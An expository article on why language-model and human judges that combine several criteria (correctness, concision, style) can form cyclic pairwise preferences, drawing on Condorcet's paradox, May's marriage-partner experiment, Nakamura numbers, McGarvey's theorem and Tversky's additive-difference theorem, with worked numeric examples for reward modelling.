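# How Judging on Several Criteria Produces Cyclic Preferences

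## Judges, criteria and cyclic preferences

In the evaluation of AI systems, a judge is a language model or a person that scores responses to a prompt or picks the better of two. Most judges consider several qualities at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, length and readability. Such a judge can prefer response A to response B, B to C, and C to A, even though each quality on its own puts the three responses in a consistent order. This cycle leaves the judge without a favourite, since for each response there is another that the judge prefers. The same pattern occurs in elections, where it is called the Condorcet paradox after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed it in 1785.

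### What a judge does

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so a simple program cannot mark the responses, and paying people to mark them is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong language model could mark them instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Developers now use language models as judges to compare models and pick the best of several responses.

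Judges also supply the training signal in reinforcement learning. A model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. For open-ended tasks, developers have traditionally collected human comparisons and used them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response one number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training without such a function. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained judges the responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing.

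In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response separately. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one, or rates how much better it is; many prompts also allow a tie. *JudgeStealer* (2026) lists another format, listwise judging, in which the judge ranks a set of responses from best to worst.

Pairwise judging takes more computation than scoring each response separately. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. A training method that samples eight responses to each prompt has 28 pairs to compare, or 56 comparisons if the developer shows each pair in both orders, a common precaution because judges may favour whichever response comes first. But pairwise judging can distinguish between responses that receive the same pointwise score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions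 Fail* (2026) ran GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5's pointwise scores, from 0 to 100, tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference standard favoured one response. With the two responses side by side, the same judge picked a winner in 97.9% of those cases and was right in 78.5%.

Some training set-ups turn pairwise verdicts into a number for each response. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares all pairs of responses to the same prompt and uses each response's win rate as its reward.

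### Criteria, rubrics and principles

A criterion is one respect in which a judge compares responses, such as "contains no factual errors". A rubric is a written list of criteria or checklist items, sometimes with weights, such as 2 for correctness, 2 for completeness and 1 for concision. A principle is a written instruction to favour a particular quality in a comparison, such as "choose the response that a beginner could follow more easily".

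Developers differ in how much they leave to the judge when several criteria have to yield one verdict. A sample pairwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation without weights, so the model has to weigh them itself. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more explicit method that is common in training. The judge gives a separate true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Under the rubric above, a response that is correct and concise but incomplete earns (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

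Rubrics can also be used in pairwise judging. *MatrixReward* (2026) includes a prompt that has the judge compare two responses on each rubric item and return A, B or TIE for each one. A developer can then count the verdicts, which gives the majority relation, in which A beats B when criteria holding more than half the weight favour A. If A is more correct and more concise but B is more complete, A beats B by 3 to 2.

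A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Shorter than" is transitive, for example. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A Condorcet winner is a response, or in an election a candidate, that beats every other one in pairwise comparison.

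### Condorcet's paradox

*The French Connection* (Barnett, 2020) includes in translation one of Condorcet's own examples of a Condorcet winner. Of 60 voters, 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. A wins if only first places count. But C beats A by 37 votes to 23 and B by 41 to 19, so C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first places. Condorcet thought that C should win.

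Sometimes there is no such candidate. The standard example needs only three voters and three candidates.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter has a plain, transitive ranking. The pairwise votes go as follows:

- A against B: voters 1 and 3 prefer A, voter 2 prefers B. A wins 2–1.
- B against C: voters 1 and 2 prefer B, voter 3 prefers C. B wins 2–1.
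- C against A: voters 2 and 3 prefer C, voter 1 prefers A. C wins 2–1.

So the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though the votes were counted correctly and each voter was consistent. A different pair of voters makes up the majority each time, which the phrase "the majority" obscures. No voter can belong to all three majorities, since that voter would need a cyclic ranking.

With a cycle, the order of the votes can decide the outcome, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If the group votes first on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

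Condorcet supported pairwise voting despite this. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he called such results "contradictory systems" and spent several pages on how to proceed when one occurred. He wanted to find the candidate most likely to be the correct choice, and he regarded votes as evidence from fallible people about which candidate would serve the common good.

### Criteria in the place of voters

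When a single judge compares responses on several criteria, the responses correspond to candidates, the criteria to voters, and the judge to the electorate. Correctness may rank A over B over C, as voter 1 did, while concision or style may rank the three in some other order. The item-by-item verdicts in *MatrixReward* resemble ballots, and a judge that decides by counting them can run into the same cycle as the electorate.

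Disagreement between criteria should be read differently from disagreement between judges. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to the training of language models, that standard methods treat conflicting human labels as noisy observations of one common truth. This is close to Condorcet's view of votes, and it is sometimes reasonable for human annotators, since two people who disagree about whether a proof is valid cannot both be right. It is much less natural for criteria. When the shorter response is also the less complete one, concision and completeness favor different responses, and more careful measurement will not remove the conflict because neither criterion is a faulty measurement of the other.

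The analogy with voting also has a limit. A ranked ballot records only order, while a judge may have a score for each response on each criterion and can take into account how large the differences are. It doesn't have to count criteria the way an election counts voters. Whether its preferences can cycle depends on how it combines the criteria.

### Preference probabilities

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair because the model samples its output at random, the order of the responses matters, or the developer draws a principle at random for each comparison. Its preference can therefore be described by P(A ≻ B), the probability that it prefers A to B. If ties are excluded, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to 1. In the literature on human feedback, the same symbol usually stands for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A.

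The convention in Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, is to say that A is preferred to B when P(A ≻ B) is greater than 1/2. A set of preference probabilities is cyclic when every step of some cycle lies above one half:

P(A ≻ B) > 1/2, P(B ≻ C) > 1/2, P(C ≻ A) > 1/2.

In Condorcet's example, with one of the three voters drawn at random, each of these probabilities is 2/3. The three groups need not be equal in size. Pásztor and colleagues take a population made up of the same three rankings in any proportions and work out the probabilities. Suppose that 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, that 35% rank them B, C, A, and that 25% rank them C, A, B. Then

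- P(A ≻ B) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65,
- P(B ≻ C) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75,
- P(C ≻ A) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

All three exceed one half, so the preferences are cyclic. In general, a cycle arises when each group makes up less than half of the population. If one group exceeds half, its ranking decides every comparison and there is no cycle.

This definition concerns probabilities, not single verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each of its preference probabilities is exactly one half. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured non-transitive preferences in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. How much of such behaviour comes from a real conflict between criteria and how much from noise is a separate question.

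### Why one score per response excludes cycles

Suppose that every response has a single score s, and that the judge prefers the response with the higher score. Then a cycle would require the following:

1. The judge prefers A to B, so s(A) > s(B).
2. The judge prefers B to C, so s(B) > s(C), and therefore s(A) > s(C).
3. The judge prefers C to A, so s(C) > s(A), which contradicts line 2.

The argument holds however the score is produced, whether by summing forty criteria or by running a very large network. It also rules out longer cycles, because a sequence of scores that falls at every step cannot return to its starting value.

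Adding chance doesn't help either. Reward models usually treat P(A ≻ B) as an increasing function of the gap s(A) − s(B) that equals 1/2 when the gap is zero. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the S-shaped logistic function. Under any such function, P(A ≻ B) exceeds 1/2 exactly when s(A) exceeds s(B), so the three lines apply again.

A pointwise judge cannot produce cyclic preferences if it scores each response once and those scores settle every comparison. The same holds for the weighted rubric reward that Zhang and colleagues describe, because its output is one number per response. A pairwise judge's preferences may be transitive, but the format does not guarantee this.

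Any ranking has the same restriction, because positions in a ranking work like scores. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a leaderboard that orders the three must contradict at least one of those preferences. Win rates cannot represent the cycle either. Within the cycle each response wins one comparison and loses one, so all three have a win rate of one half, and a model trained on that reward would learn that they are equally good, even though the judge preferred one response in every pair.

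When a reward model is fitted to cyclic data, its ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose first that the data cover all pairs equally. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem for the idealised case with unlimited data and a Bradley–Terry model that can give each response whatever score fits best. The fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda score, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn rival. In the population above, A beats its two rivals with probabilities 0.65 and 0.40, an average of 0.525. B averages 0.55 and C averages 0.425, so the reward model puts B first, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. Some developers reduce the labels on each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting. The model then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, and here all three tie because each wins one.

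Pásztor and colleagues consider data with comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. The fitted model ranks A above B and B above C, so a policy that maximises this reward always answers with A. With the proportions above, the model would also predict that about 85% of annotators prefer A to C, when 40% do. If the comparisons of A with B are missing instead, B comes first, and if those of B with C are missing, C does. The same population, with fixed preferences, can thus produce three different "best" responses, depending on which pair is missing.

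## How a majority of consistent criteria can form a cycle

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot how far away the Moon is, and that a judge has three responses to compare.

- A: "The Moon's distance from Earth varies over its orbit, but on average it is about 384,400 kilometres."
- B: "approx 380000 km"
- C: "The Moon is about 400,000 kilometres away."

The judge uses three criteria of equal weight: correctness, concision and style. The average distance is about 384,400 km, so A ranks first on correctness, followed by B, which is off by 4,400 km, and C, which is off by 15,600 km. B ranks first on concision with 3 words, followed by C with 7 and A with 17. Suppose the judge ranks C first on style because it is a plain sentence, A second because it delays the number, and B last because it is an unpunctuated fragment.

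| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Concision | B | C | A |
| Style | C | A | B |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters. If the judge prefers whichever response wins on more criteria, the comparisons go as follows.

| Comparison | Correctness favours | Concision favours | Style favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
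| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

The judge therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could give a sound reason for each preference: A is more accurate than B and better written, B is more accurate than C and shorter, and C is shorter than A and better written. These reasons are all true and consistent with one another, but they differ from one preference to the next. In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi points out that, for choice in general, the grounds for preferring A to B may differ from the grounds for preferring B to C, so neither set of grounds necessarily favours A over C.

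The rule also ignores how much a response wins by, so B's lead of 4 words over C counts as much as C's lead of 10 words over A. Rules that use the size of these leads can behave differently, and the next section covers them.

### May's marriage partners

The idea that one person's criteria can be treated like Condorcet's voters goes back at least to the mathematician Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May was criticizing utility theory, which represents a person's preferences by a single number for each option and therefore cannot represent cycles. He argued that we should expect people who choose by numerous criteria to have circular preferences, and that utility theory therefore fails even as an approximation in many economic situations.

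Part of his evidence came from an informal experiment, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* (1988), describe in detail. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. There were three candidates:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
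| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Intelligence ranks the candidates A, B, C, looks rank them B, C, A, and wealth ranks them C, A, B. A student who preferred whichever candidate ranked higher on two of the three attributes would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Of the 62 students, 17 gave cyclic answers, all in this direction. The other 45 ordered the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

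May took the shared direction as evidence that the 17 students were applying majority rule to the attributes. Random guessing is a poor explanation, because if each cycle had been equally likely to run either way, the chance of all 17 running in the predicted direction would have been about 1 in 131,000. Mistakes by students with a settled ranking are harder to rule out, because a student who ranked the candidates by intelligence and then answered wrongly on A against C would produce the same cycle. But A and C are the furthest apart in intelligence, so such a student was least likely to make a mistake on that pair.

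Even on May's reading, only 27% of the students counted attributes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that the students did not find majority rule overwhelmingly appealing. Those who avoided a cycle apparently either treated one attribute as decisive or traded the attributes off against each other. People are more inclined to make such trade-offs once they notice that their choices form a cycle. A language model that receives each pair in a separate prompt cannot detect a cycle in its choices.

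Wang, He and He later studied the same kind of choice in *Transitive Mate Preferences*. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. The researchers then fitted four models that require transitive preferences and four that allow intransitive ones, and overall the transitive models accounted better for the choices. May's experiment is best read as showing that some people will count criteria when the options are arranged so that doing so produces a cycle. It is weak evidence that people usually choose this way.

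A machine can follow the rule without exception. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, credit May with the observation and call the rule "best two-out-of-three". They illustrate it with a robot judged on position, speed and stability, where the behaviour that is better on two of the three is preferred. They also built a test task on this rule, using a standard simulation of a walking robot, with preferences that no single reward per behaviour could represent. The optimal policy in that task visits all three features equally often.

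### When a cycle is possible

Whether counting criteria can produce cyclic preferences depends on how many criteria there are, how many a response must win to be preferred, and how many responses the judge compares.

Suppose n criteria have equal weight and each ranks the responses consistently. A response beats another if at least q of the n criteria favour it, where q is more than half of n. Suppose also that m responses form a cycle, in which R₁ beats R₂, R₂ beats R₃, and so on until Rₘ beats R₁. Each of these m wins is a link, and a criterion dissents from a link if it does not favour the winner.

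1. At least q criteria favour the winner of each link, so at most n − q dissent from it. Over the whole cycle there are at most m(n − q) dissents.
2. Every criterion dissents from at least one link. A criterion that agreed with all of them would put R₁ above R₂, R₂ above R₃, and finally Rₘ above R₁. It would then have to put R₁ above itself, which no ranking does. So there are at least n dissents.
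3. Both can be true only if m(n − q) ≥ n.

The condition m(n − q) ≥ n is also sufficient. Repeatedly moving the top response of the ranking R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ to the bottom gives m rankings, including the original. Each ranking contradicts exactly one link, the one in which its last response beats its first. If the n criteria are spread over these rankings as evenly as possible, the condition ensures that no ranking is assigned to more than n − q criteria. At most n − q criteria therefore contradict any link, so every link holds. In the Moon example, n is 3, q is 2 and m is 3, so both sides of the inequality equal 3 and the condition is only just met.

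The shortest possible cycle therefore contains n/(n − q) responses, rounded up to a whole number. Game theorists call this the Nakamura number of the rule, after Kenjiro Nakamura. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) credits the equal-weight formula to work published in the 1970s by Ferejohn and Grether, Nakamura, and Peleg. The general definition uses winning coalitions, which here are sets of criteria large enough to decide a comparison. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. This restates step 2, because the criteria that favour each link form a winning coalition, and a criterion that belonged to all of them would have a cyclic ranking, which a consistent criterion cannot have. If a response has to win on every criterion, q equals n, and no cycle of any length is possible because no criterion can oppose any link.

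For a simple majority the formula gives these values:

| Criteria | Needed to win | Dissenters allowed per link | Shortest possible cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 responses |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 responses |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 responses |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 responses |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 responses |

From five criteria upwards the answer is always three.

The same counting shows that when three criteria produce a three-cycle, every win in it must be 2–1, as in the Moon example. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) points out that any ranking agrees with only one or two links of a three-cycle, so across three criteria there are at most six agreements. Each of the three links needs at least two, which accounts for all six.

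A simple majority cannot produce a three-cycle in which one response beats another on every criterion, however many criteria there are. Each consistent criterion must rank at least one of the cycle's three pairs the opposite way, so n criteria must produce at least n opposite rankings in total. If one pair has none and the other two have fewer than n/2 each, the total is less than n. At every step of a three-cycle, the preferred response must therefore be better on some criteria and worse on others.

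A stricter threshold rules out short cycles but still allows longer ones. If a response must win on q of n criteria to beat another, a cycle of m responses is possible whenever q/n is at most 1 − 1/m. Requiring more than two thirds of the criteria therefore rules out cycles of three. MacIver (2017) explains in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that the threshold has to rise with the number of options, because the rotations of a ranking of N options always produce a cycle in which each option beats the next in a share 1 − 1/N of the rankings. A developer comparing eight responses to a prompt would need a threshold above seven eighths, or nine items on a ten-item checklist, and many pairs would then have no winner.

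Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example that shows how weak the protection is. Suppose a rule prefers one option to another when it ranks higher on eleven of twelve equally important dimensions. This rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options, even though such a large advantage makes it very tempting to judge the first option better. The formula gives the same number of options, since 12/(12 − 11) = 12.

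### Four criteria and the tie-break

Four equal criteria cannot produce a majority cycle of three options, however each criterion ranks them. A win takes three of the four criteria, so at most one can disagree with each link, which allows at most three disagreements around the cycle. But each consistent criterion must disagree with at least one link, so four criteria produce at least four disagreements.

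Now add a fourth response, D, and let the criteria be the four rotations:

- correctness ranks the responses A, B, C, D
- concision ranks them B, C, D, A
- style ranks them C, D, A, B
- helpfulness ranks them D, A, B, C

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each time by three criteria to one, so the four responses form a cycle. No three of them do, because A ties with C and B ties with D, at two criteria each.

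A developer who checks a judge for cycles by testing responses three at a time would miss this cycle. Such a test is reliable only if every comparison has a winner. If A beat C instead of tying, then A, C and D would form a cycle, because C beats D and D beats A. If C beat A, then A, B and C would form one. Repeating this reasoning shows that, without ties, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

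Judges are often told to avoid ties, and a tie-break can bring back the three-cycle that four equally weighted criteria otherwise rule out. For example, the three responses about the Moon could also be judged on a fourth criterion, helpfulness, that ranks them in the same order as correctness.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Correctness | A | B | C |
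| Concision | B | C | A |
| Style | C | A | B |

A beats B on three of the four criteria, losing only on concision, and B beats C on three, losing only on style. A and C tie, because A is better on helpfulness and correctness while C is better on concision and style. Without a tie-break there is no cycle, and A is the only unbeaten response.

Whether the judge's preferences form a cycle depends on the tie-break, though either instruction looks harmless on its own. If the developer tells the judge to break ties in favor of the more concise response, C beats A, which completes the cycle. If the more correct response wins ties instead, A beats C and the judge ranks the responses A, B, C.

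If the judge breaks the tie between A and C with a coin toss, a cycle appears in about half of the runs, so a developer who looks at single verdicts will sometimes find one. But the judge then prefers C to A with probability exactly one half, so its preference probabilities are not cyclic. If the judge instead breaks ties in favour of whichever response it sees first, the order the developer chooses determines whether there is a cycle.

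### Unequal weights

A tie-break by concision has the same effect as giving concision slightly more weight than the other three criteria, so the condition needs a more general version that covers weights. Let the weights add up to 1, and let the majority relation decide each comparison.

A three-cycle is possible exactly when the criteria can be divided into three groups that each weigh less than one half. This condition is necessary because a consistent criterion must dissent from at least one link in any three-cycle, so each criterion can be assigned to a link it dissents from. The criteria assigned to a link must together weigh less than one half, or the link would fail. The condition is sufficient because if one group ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, each link in the cycle has only one group against it.

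A rubric might give correctness a weight of 0.4 and helpfulness, concision and style 0.2 each. One suitable division has three groups: correctness (0.4), helpfulness and concision (0.4 together), and style (0.2).

| Criterion | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | B, C, A |
| Concision | 0.2 | B, C, A |
| Style | 0.2 | C, A, B |

The comparisons come out as follows:

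- A beats B with a weight of 0.6, from correctness and style.
- B beats C with a weight of 0.8, from correctness, helpfulness and concision.
- C beats A with a weight of 0.6, from helpfulness, concision and style.

Four equal criteria have weights of 0.25 each. Dividing them into three groups puts at least two in the same group, which then weighs at least one half, so a three-cycle is impossible. Raising the weight of correctness to 0.4 makes the cycle possible. A modest increase in one criterion's weight can therefore make the judge less consistent, although a developer might expect the opposite.

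A large enough increase in the weight on correctness removes the cycles. If the weight is above one half, the more correct response wins every comparison, so the majority relation is the same as the correctness ranking. A weight of exactly one half also prevents cycles, because a response can then win only if it is the more correct one. In both cases, the other criteria can never outvote correctness.

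This protection can fail when the heaviest criterion is a yes-or-no item, because responses can tie on it. Suppose that correctness weighs 0.55, three other criteria weigh 0.15 each, and all three responses are correct. Under the majority relation, every comparison is then a tie, because the other criteria together weigh only 0.45. But a developer may instead ignore tied criteria and compare the remaining weight on each side. The three lighter criteria then decide, and if they rank the responses as Condorcet's voters did, the judge's preferences form a cycle in which each response beats another by 0.30 to 0.15.

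Weights below one half can produce a cycle even when they are not similar. In the rubric with 2 points for correctness, 2 for completeness and 1 for concision, any two criteria hold more than half of the 5 points, so concision has as much influence on who wins as either of the others. Under the majority relation, this rubric therefore gives the same results as one with equal weights, including any cycles.

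If every criterion weighs less than one half, three responses can form a cycle unless there are exactly four criteria of equal weight. The proof starts with each criterion as its own group and keeps merging pairs of groups that together weigh less than one half until no such pair is left. Suppose k groups remain. Each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs now weighs at least one half, so the weights of all the pairs add up to at least k(k − 1)/4. This sum also equals k − 1, because each group belongs to k − 1 pairs and the groups weigh 1 in total. Hence k is at most 4. It is also at least 3, because two groups that each weigh less than one half cannot add up to 1. If k is 3, the criteria are already divided into three groups that each weigh less than one half, as a cycle requires. If k is 4, every group must weigh exactly one quarter. If one of these groups contains several criteria, the developer can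 split it between two of the other groups, which again leaves three groups below one half. This is impossible only when all four groups are single criteria.

### McGarvey's theorem

McGarvey proved in 1953 that, with enough voters, pairwise majorities can form any pattern, not just a single cycle. So if someone picked a winner for every pair of responses at random, some set of consistent criteria, each acting as a voter, would produce the same winners by majority. *What majority decisions are possible* states the theorem in a form that also allows ties, so some pairs can have no winner.

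McGarvey's construction uses two criteria for each pair of responses. Suppose there are four responses and A should beat B. One criterion ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. Both put A above B. They disagree on every other pair, so together they add two votes for A over B and cancel out elsewhere. Repeating this for each pair gives the desired pattern of wins. With m responses it takes m(m − 1) criteria, which is 12 for four responses and 56 for eight. Every win is as narrow as it can be without a tie, so with eight responses each majority would be 29 to 27.

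No developer would write criteria like these, and far fewer are usually enough. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that the number of criteria sufficient to produce every pattern of wins among m responses grows only in proportion to m/log m. For small rubrics, the exact limits are partly known. Three equally weighted criteria can produce every pattern among up to seven responses, but not among eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that five criteria can produce every pattern among up to twelve responses, more than was previously known. The computer search covered the roughly 900 million patterns among eleven responses and every way of adding a twelfth, and majorities of three to two were always enough.

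There are patterns on 22 responses that five criteria cannot produce. These patterns are almost perfectly balanced. In one of them, every response beats either 10 or 11 of the other 21. It is still unknown at what number of responses, between 13 and 22, five criteria first fail to produce every pattern.

Some training set-ups compare eight responses to a prompt, which is well within the number that five criteria can cover. Any set of winners for the 28 pairs could come from a majority of five criteria that each rank the responses consistently. Cycles in the verdicts, however many there are, therefore cannot by themselves prove that the judge applied any single criterion inconsistently. The theorem shows that such cycles are possible but does not establish how often real criteria produce them.

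## Which ways of combining criteria can cycle

When a judge considers the size of each lead, whether its preferences can cycle depends on how it treats large and small leads. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) described a family of rules that covers many possible judges and proved which of those rules are always transitive.

### The additive-difference rule

Write u_k(A) for the score of response A on criterion k. An additive-difference rule compares A with B in three steps:

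1. On each criterion, subtract B's score from A's. The result is the gap, u_k(A) − u_k(B).
2. Apply a function f_k to the gap, to find how much it counts for or against A.
3. Add up the results. If the total is positive, the judge prefers A, and if it is negative, the judge prefers B.

In symbols, the judge prefers A to B when

Σ_k f_k(u_k(A) − u_k(B)) > 0.

Tversky required each function to be odd, increasing and continuous. "Odd" means that f_k(−δ) = −f_k(δ), so swapping the two responses reverses the verdict. "Increasing" means that a larger lead always counts for more, and "continuous" means that a tiny change in a gap never makes the function's value jump.

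Tversky contrasted this procedure with one that first gives each option an overall value and then compares the values. Pairwise and pointwise judging differ in the same way. He thought people often had good reason to compare one criterion at a time. It is easier to say which of two candidates is more intelligent than to say how much intelligence makes up for a lack of emotional stability. And if one option is slightly better on every criterion, someone comparing them this way sees it at once.

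The two procedures agree when every function is linear, f_k(δ) = w_k δ. The total is then

Σ_k w_k u_k(A) − Σ_k w_k u_k(B),

which is the difference between two weighted sums, one for each response. A judge with fixed weights therefore prefers the response with the higher weighted sum, and its preferences cannot cycle.

### Tversky's theorem

Tversky proved that the answer depends on the number of criteria:

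- With one criterion, the rule is always transitive.
- With two criteria, it is transitive exactly when f₁(δ) = f₂(tδ) for some positive number t. The two functions must be the same apart from a change of units.
- With three or more criteria, it is transitive exactly when every function is linear.

The proof uses exact ties. Suppose that A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. Improving A slightly makes it beat B, and worsening C slightly makes B beat C. If the changes are small enough, C still beats A, so the three form a cycle. If A beats C instead, the same argument applies with A and C swapped. So under a transitive rule, A and C must also tie.

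Suppose there are two criteria, and a gain of a on the first offsets a loss of b on the second, so f₁(a) = f₂(b). Making this trade twice gives two ties, so the double trade must also be a tie, and f₁(2a) = f₂(2b). The same holds for any number of repetitions, for fractions of the trade and, by continuity, for every amount in between. Hence f₁(δ) = f₂(tδ), with t = b/a.

With three criteria, this holds for each pair, so after a change of units all three criteria use the same function f. Suppose that gains of a and b on two criteria offset a loss of c on the third, so that f(a) + f(b) = f(c). Any two such trades must combine into another tie. So if gains of a′ and b′ offset a loss of c′, then gains of a + a′ and b + b′ offset a loss of c + c′. Since f is continuous, this makes c a linear function of a and b. A gain of a alone offsets a loss of a, and the same is true of b, so c = a + b. Therefore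 f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are linear.

With two criteria, the functions applied to the gaps can be curved without producing cycles, because the judge weighs only one gain against one loss. If both criteria use the same increasing function, the judge prefers the option with the larger advantage, whatever the function's shape, and so in effect compares totals.

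The proof lets the gaps vary freely over a continuous range. A non-linear function therefore guarantees a cycle among some possible responses, but not among the few that a judge compares. The theorem also does not cover functions with jumps or flat stretches. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) point out that strictly increasing functions cannot represent a threshold below which a difference goes unnoticed. A "weak" version of the model, which Bouyssou introduced in 1986, allows flat stretches. Counting criteria uses only the sign of each gap, so its function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. For such rules, one has to look for cycles directly.

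### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a judge scores three responses from 0 to 10.

| Response | Correctness | Concision | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

Each criterion ranks the responses the way one of Condorcet's voters ranked the candidates. The next table lists the gaps for correctness, then concision, then style, and combines them in three ways. A positive result favours the response named first.

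| Comparison | Gaps | Sum of gaps | Sum with gaps capped at 1 | Sum of cubed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4, −6, +3 | +1 | +1 | −125 |
| B against C | +3, +3, −6 | 0 | +1 | −162 |
| C against A | −7, +3, +3 | −1 | +1 | −289 |

An equally weighted sum puts A first and leaves B and C tied. Other weights can put B or C first, but any fixed set of weights gives a consistent order.

Capping the gaps at 1 produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cap reduces A's lead of 7 over C on correctness to 1, and C's two leads of 3 to 1 each, so C wins by 2 to 1. Loosening the cap does not necessarily remove the cycle, since every cap below 6 points gives the same one for these scores.

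Cubing the gaps, which exaggerates large leads, also produces a cycle, but in the opposite direction, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. So a developer cannot avoid cycles simply by making large leads count for more.

A comparison scale can impose a cap that nobody intended. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two responses on each checklist item, using a five-point scale. They averaged repeated ratings and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1. Once a response has earned the top rating on an item, any further advantage on that item makes no difference. If a developer then averages the items into one verdict, the combined rule limits the effect of large leads just as a deliberate cap would.

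Two criteria are enough for a cycle if they have the same cap but different weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 2 and concision a weight of 1, and the judge caps every gap at 10 points before applying the weights.

| Response | Correctness | Concision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

B beats A because it gains 10 points on concision and loses only 8 on correctness. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, with 16 points on correctness against 10 on concision, because the cap reduces C's concision lead from 20 to 10. If the two weights were equal, the capped rule could produce ties but no cycle, because a response could win only with the higher total.

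### Averaging scores and averaging probabilities

Many judges report how likely one response is to be better than another. A developer who wants one overall probability can average over the criteria at either of two points, and the results differ even if the weights are the same.

One method averages each response's scores first and then converts the difference between two averages into a probability. With the scores above, the averages are 6.33 for A and 6 for both B and C. The logistic function then gives P(A ≻ B) = 0.58, P(B ≻ C) = 0.50 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.42. This method cannot produce a cycle, because each response still has a single score.

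The other option is to convert the gap on each criterion into a probability and average the probabilities.

| Comparison | Correctness | Concision | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| C against A | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.64 |

All three averages exceed one half, so the preferences are cyclic. The logistic curve compresses large gaps, much as a cap does. A gap of 3 already gives a probability of 0.953, so widening the gap to 7 adds less than 0.05.

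Averaging probabilities is an additive-difference rule in which the function for each criterion is the win probability minus one half. This function is odd, increasing and continuous, so by Tversky's theorem some responses must form a cycle when there are three or more criteria. A flatter curve makes a cycle less likely for a given set of responses but does not rule it out. If the developer divides every gap by 5 before applying the logistic function, the judge ranks the three responses A, B, C. But if A's correctness score is 9 instead of 10, the responses form a cycle again, with each probability at about 0.51.

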